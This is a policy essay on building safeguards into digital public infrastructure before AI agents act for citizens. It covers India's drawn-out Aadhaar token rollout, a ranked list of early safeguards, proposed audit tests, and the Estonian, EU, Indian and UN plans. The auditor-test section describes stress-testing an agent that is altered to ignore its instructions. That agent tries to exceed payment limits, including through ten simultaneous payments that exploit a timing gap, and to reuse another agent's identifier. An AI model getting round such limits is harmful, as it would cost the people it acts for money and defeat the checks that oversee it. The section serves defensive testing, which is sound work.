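Ukraine has tried harder than most countries to supply its own AI technology, but it is replacing only some of its foreign suppliers. Fedorov called this a matter of "national security and data protection", and the ministry is developing a national language model, Siaivo, with the mobile operator Kyivstar. By the end of September it had reached a version with 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small beside the leading commercial models. The country's planned AI computing centre is a project with the American chipmaker Nvidia, and the voice assistant on the Diia website uses technology from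 ElevenLabs, a US company, according to *Дія.AI: голосовое управление госуслугами запущено в Украине* (2026).

If a country downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, the foreign company that made the model cannot watch the agent, change it or switch it off. The country still depends on that company for the next version, and it may get a weaker agent. If the weaker agent makes twice as many mistakes on tax returns, taxpayers face those extra mistakes every year, whereas a foreign shutdown may never happen.

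For routine questions a smaller domestic model is probably good enough, and Estonia plans a language model adapted to Estonian for Bürokratt. For harder work, it seems more realistic for a small country to accept several foreign providers and keep the mandates in its own register, so that Alice could move her mandate to another provider in an afternoon. An office can test how much it depends on its main foreign supplier by turning that supplier off for a day and counting the services that stop.

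## Which safeguards to build in before agents arrive

A country that relies too heavily on one foreign supplier can add others later, but changing an identity number or a message format is much harder once thousands of services have built on it. India ran into this problem when it tried to protect Aadhaar numbers after issuing more than a billion.

### India's late change

UIDAI issued the first Aadhaar number in September 2010. By January 2018 there were more than 1.19 billion, and banks, phone companies and welfare offices had stored them in their own databases. That month UIDAI announced virtual numbers that people could give out instead of their Aadhaar numbers, and tokens that most organisations would store instead. *Enhancing Privacy of Aadhaar holders* (2018) gave everyone who checked Aadhaar until 1 June, less than five months, to change their software and train their staff.

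UIDAI then extended the deadline at least seven times. Its *Implementation of Virtual ID and UID Token and Limited e-KYC* (2018) records the first move, to 1 July. Banks and most others then got until the end of August, then the end of October (Business Standard's *UIDAI extends deadline to implement Aadhaar virtual ID till October-end*), then the end of January (Biometric Update's *Virtual ID deadline extended again*). UIDAI granted three more extensions in 2019. The one in June, *Implementation of Virtual ID and UID Token and Limited e-KYC* (2019), ran to 31 July, 14 months after the original date.

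UIDAI applied some pressure by announcing, in a press statement (UIDAI, 2018), a charge of 0.20 rupees per transaction for phone companies and e-signature providers still on the old system after June, though it waived July's charges for those that finished switching that month. But UIDAI was also late with its own part. Version 0.9 of the manual for the tool it offered organisations to swap stored numbers for tokens, *Aadhaar Tokenize API* (UIDAI, 2018), is dated eight weeks after the original deadline.

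UIDAI announced the April 2019 extension in another circular, after requests from NPCI, which reported that banks were at different stages of the work. There was also a fear that rations and subsidies would be disrupted. UIDAI could have cut off the late banks, but that would have hurt their customers.

Simple arithmetic shows why late changes drag on. Suppose each service has a 99% chance of finishing a change on time. If 20 services must change, the chance that all of them finish is

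0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

With 3,000 services, the chance that all of them finish on time is practically zero, and about 30 will be late. Until those 30 finish, the shared system also has to accept the old format, so anyone who wants to avoid the new safeguard can keep using the old format.

Few people seem to have used the virtual numbers. *State of Aadhaar 2019* (2019), a large household survey, found that between 4% and 19% of Aadhaar holders had used each of four newer features, including virtual numbers. About 77% had used none of them. Most people still handed over the card (84%) or a photocopy (72%). Most of the new features required a correct linked mobile number, which only 39% had. Uptake may have grown since the survey, which came about a year after the launch, but UIDAI doesn't appear to publish a count of virtual numbers.

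Low uptake doesn't mean the tokens failed, because a bank can store a token without its customer doing anything. The virtual number was optional, so its success depended on a billion people changing a habit. Eight years later, UIDAI is still adding protections, and its current app lets people share selected facts from a signed credential (UIDAI, 2026).

### What has to come first

SpruceID argues that today's design choices will decide whether governments can accommodate agents with a configuration change or need a full redesign. The company would profit if governments bought early, but India's experience supports its argument. That doesn't make every safeguard urgent. A useful way to sort them is to ask who would have to change something if a safeguard were added later.

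| Safeguard | Who would have to change if it came later |
|---|---|
| Separate identity for agents | Every service's login and logs; old entries would stay unlabelled |
| Limits that the shared system enforces | The operator, the banks or offices, and every provider that had built on looser access |
| Sector-specific identifiers | Every database, plus copies that nobody can recall |
| Revocation that reaches every service | Every service that accepts a mandate |
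| Open entry for agent providers | One registrar, against the wishes of the firms already admitted |
| Fees | One regulator |
| Liability tables | One regulator, with some notice |
| Certification | One certifier, and the providers it inspects |

Open entry is on the early list because firms that are already in will resist it later, even though a registrar's rules are quick to change. NPCI set its market-share cap on UPI apps after two of them had exceeded it, and it still hasn't applied the cap to them.

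Liability rules are easier to add later. The Reserve Bank could apply its payment fraud rules about six months after announcing them because they change who pays for losses and leave the payment messages mostly unchanged. But people may lose money before detailed rules exist, so a country should launch with a simple default rule, such as requiring the agent provider to produce its records or pay, and work out the details from real disputes. This depends on logs that identify the agent, which is another reason to give agents a separate identity first.

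Fees are technically easy to add but can be politically hard, as India's delayed merchant fee on UPI shows. A country that expects to charge agent providers should announce that at the start, even if the fee is zero for some years.

Certification is the most debatable safeguard to require before agents arrive. Inspectors don't yet know which failures are common, and the European wallet shows what can happen when a launch depends on certification rules that aren't ready. But admitting agents that nobody has inspected seems reckless, so certification can wait only if limits and revocation already work, since these keep an uninspected agent's mistakes small and let someone stop it.

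### Five tests for an auditor

To test whether agents have separate identities, the auditor has ten people and ten agents file the same test return, each agent under its own mandate. A clerk who wasn't there then reads the office's log, and the scheme fails if the clerk can't identify the agents and the principal behind each. The auditor also copies one agent's identifier into another program without the agent's key, and the scheme fails if it accepts that program. Neither test detects an agent that uses its principal's password, so the auditor should also do the same task once under the agent's mandate and once with the password, and fail the scheme if the password is quicker or allows more.

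To test the limits, the auditor alters an agent so that it ignores its instructions, then has it request one rupee more than its limit and a record outside its mandate. If the limit is 5,000 rupees, the agent should also send ten payments of 1,000 at the same instant. Each is allowed on its own, but a system that checks the remaining allowance before it has recorded the other payments will let all ten through. The system fails the test if any request beyond the limit succeeds. The auditor should also try to break every limit that the app lets a person set, because Meera could wrongly rely on a weekly budget that only the agent checks.

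To test sector-specific identifiers, the auditor takes the health and tax records of 1,000 volunteers, removes the names and birth dates, and tries to pair them using whatever identifiers remain. Random pairing gets one person right on average, and five or more less than once in 200 attempts. Five correct pairs would therefore be a sensible threshold for failure. The test must include the agents' identifiers, because an agent that shows the same code at the clinic and the tax office links the two records just as a shared number would.

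An audit should measure how long a revoked mandate keeps working. The auditor revokes a mandate at 10.00 and has the agent keep trying at many services until each one refuses. The auditor then records the time of the last acceptance, since an average would hide a single slow service. A limit of one minute seems reasonable for payments and filings, and an hour for reading records. If the auditor tries 300 services out of 3,000 and all refuse in time, about 1% of the total, or 30 services, could still be failing. It is therefore worth testing every service that moves money or changes a record, and sampling the others. SpruceID raises the case of a permission withdrawn in the middle of a task, so the auditor should also revoke a mandate while the agent is partway through a form.

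To test for open entry, the auditor submits the same agent twice, once under a well-known company's name (with its consent) and once under a two-person firm's. Researchers use matched applications like these to detect discrimination in hiring. The registrar fails if it admits only the well-known company, takes much longer over the small firm, or refuses an application without giving a written reason and a way to appeal. A person who runs an open model at home should also be able to register.

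### How the current plans do

No plan covers all five, even on paper.

| Safeguard | Estonia's agent code | European wallet | India's agent protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Promised in June; still no agreed key | No role for agents | Planned |
| Limits that the system enforces | Limits promised, enforcer not named | Yes, for releasing data | Planned, with NPCI checking |
| Sector-specific identifiers | Apparently one code everywhere | Partly, through single-use copies | Nothing public |
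| Revocation that reaches every service | Not mentioned in June | Only for services that request data | Nothing public on speed |
| Open entry | Not mentioned in June | For services, not for agents | Promised in general terms |

In its June statement, the Estonian Government promised agents a separate identity with limited and auditable powers. The statement does not cover how a person would withdraw those powers, which system would enforce the limits, or what agent providers would have to do. It also gives no launch date, and Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents Personal Identification Codes* notes that the prime minister's post gave none either. Since then, the minister in charge has described the identification code mainly as a way to distinguish people from machines.

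Estonia's existing register of permissions could fill some of these gaps. If a service looks up the mandate for every request, deleting the mandate from the register stops the agent at that service. The bill may also let providers enter freely by accident, because it gives codes to people and a provider might not need anyone's approval. CPO Magazine likens the code to a tracking number, and using the same code at every office would fail the pairing test. This adds little new risk within Estonia's government, where the personal code already fails that test.

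The European wallet does best at protecting personal data, since users approve each release and single-use copies of their credentials make their visits harder to link. Its revocation deadlines apply to services that ask for data, but not to an agent's mandate. Slides on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, nevertheless list the wallet as a possible source of signed statements that would let agents act legally. Before the wallet could be used that way, Europe would need a standard mandate credential and a deadline for revoking it.

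India's plan is the hardest to judge because NPCI has published so little. In September, Free Press Journal's *India may soon let AI agents make UPI payments without manual approval* noted that NPCI hadn't formally confirmed the proposal. Press accounts describe a protocol that would check agents' authority and limits, which is at least the right place for those checks. Vision IAS's *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol* (2026), a summary of press coverage, adds that the system should be interoperable. These accounts don't cover the grounds for refusing a provider, who would hear its appeal, or how quickly a withdrawal would take effect.

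The 2025 pilot by Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI offered "instant revocation", according to Stocktwits' *Razorpay, NPCI, OpenAI launch Agentic Payments*. Pine Labs' advice on cancelling Reserve Pay blocks is a good reason to time how long revocation takes.

### The UN's framework

The UN technology envoy's office and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published the best-known general list of safeguards, the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework, in September 2024 (DPI is digital public infrastructure). It sets out 13 risks, 18 principles and about 300 recommended processes and practices, and assigns them to stages from first conception to maintenance. A companion standard for open-source software goes further on timing and requires its main guardrails at the design stage (Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan, 2026, *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework*).

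The framework overlaps with much of the early list. Designers should unlink personal records once they have served their purpose, encourage competition, protect people from tracking and let them withdraw consent. In one item the default is "linkability", presumably a misprint for its opposite. But the framework does not cover a separate identity for software or limits for a representative. The only agents in its process titles are the "networks of human agents" who help people use the services.

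The UN updated the framework in 2025 with advice on AI and other subjects. Taneja and colleagues discuss AI as a component inside public systems that officials should be able to explain and audit. An agent that a citizen brings from outside is a different problem. AI agents dominated a panel on digital identity during the 2025 UN General Assembly, according to Biometric Update's *UN panel on digital ID and AI coasts on assumptions*, but that event was separate from the framework.

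The framework is also hard to fail, because an office can claim to have "robust data delinking mechanisms" without producing a measured result, such as five correct pairs out of 1,000. Its 300 recommendations are also little help to a ministry with a small budget that must decide what to do first.

The framework improves on the early list in two ways. First, it calls for ways to reach services without joining the digital system. This belongs among the early safeguards because a closed service counter is expensive to reopen and its staff will have left. Second, the Universal DPI Safeguards Hub calls for governments to settle outstanding policies while they build the technology. That is a good reason not to leave liability rules unsettled, and a default rule at launch would partly address the problem.

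Open-source software is a cheap place to start. More than ten countries have adopted MOSIP, an open-source identity platform. If its developers added separate identities for agents, each of those countries could get the feature from the same code, some of them before many services had connected to their ID systems.

### Could early rules freeze a bad design?

A country that writes safeguards into law now may choose badly. *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management* (Fayad, 2026) finds no standard that covers the whole chain from a person to the last agent acting for them. OAuth, the usual basis for access tokens, has no good way to represent several handovers, and signed credentials cannot be revoked at scale. SpruceID finds no government running agent authorisation at scale, so there is little experience to learn from.

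This is a strong argument against writing a particular format into law, but not against the tests. A law can require that a service be able to tell an agent from its principal and that a withdrawal take effect within a minute, and leave the format to a technical rule that an agency can update. Liivak likewise expects the law to develop service by service. Results are harder to enforce than formats, though, because an office can copy a format but has to be tested for a result, and someone needs a budget for the testing.

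Designers can also leave room for change by including a version number and empty fields for the agent and the mandate in a new system, much as X-Road's messages have an optional field for a represented party. If the fields turn out to be useless, they will have added only a few characters to each message.

Waiting for a perfect design also causes problems, because services make their own choices in the meantime. Fayad warns that everybody loses if each platform invents its own identity model. If 300 offices each devise a way of admitting agents, a later national rule will have to replace them all.

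### Small developers

Registration can also keep small developers out. If it requires an audit that costs 50,000 euros, a provider with a million customers pays 5 cents per customer, while one with 1,000 customers pays 50 euros. A minimum net worth, like the one India requires of consent managers, would have the same effect. Registers of agents are so new that there is little evidence on how many developers they would deter.

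The burden could depend on what an agent may do:

- An agent that only prepares drafts for a person to submit needs a named contact and a key.
- An agent that pays or files within a small limit also has to pass automatic tests, which the registrar runs free of charge.
- An agent with higher limits needs an independent audit.

This would let a student release a form-filling agent on the day she finishes it. A large company could get around the thresholds by splitting one agent into twenty small ones, so they should apply to all of a provider's agents combined. Fraudsters could also open a new company each time the registrar bans one, so new providers would need a low limit on their combined payments for the first few months.

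### A narrow start or an end date

Pilots are the usual way to deal with uncertainty, and India has run at least two. *NPCI & Anthropic Test AI-Driven Shopping* (Patil, 2026) describes one in which a closed group ordered groceries or meals through the Claude assistant, with automatic payments of up to 15,000 rupees. The earlier Razorpay pilot was also private at first, but Razorpay called it "just the first step" and planned to move it into full production over the following months, according to PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*.

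Small pilots limit the damage, but they have to be big enough to measure the error rate. If 5,000 people each make four agent payments a week, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean two wrong payments out of 20,000 each week. After five weeks there would be about ten errors, and the true error rate could still be half or nearly double the measured rate. After six months there would be about 50, and the uncertainty would narrow to roughly 30% either way. These estimates assume that people notice the errors and that the organisers publish them. The UN framework sensibly calls for an archive of pilot results.

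Estonia's plan for one agent per person limits the number of agents, but any office could start storing the new codes from the first day, so a bad format could still spread. Limiting which services take part would be safer. Estonia would learn more from three offices that pass all the tests than from 300 that accept a bare code.

Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses on a fixed day unless parliament renews it, so the scheme ends if nobody acts. UIDAI's deadlines and NPCI's cap had the opposite default, because old practices continued whenever the regulator hesitated. A sunset clause can still fail if the scheme becomes popular, since parliament would be unlikely to switch off a service that a million people use every week, whatever the test results.

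The two methods therefore work better together, because a small trial is easier to end. Estonia could limit its agent codes to a few services and tens of thousands of people, and set the scheme to expire in April 2028, when the information authority's project on checking agents is due to finish. Parliament would renew it only if the five tests had been run and the results published. If the scheme expired, the codes would stop working, but the logs would have to be kept for as long as the tax board can reassess a return.
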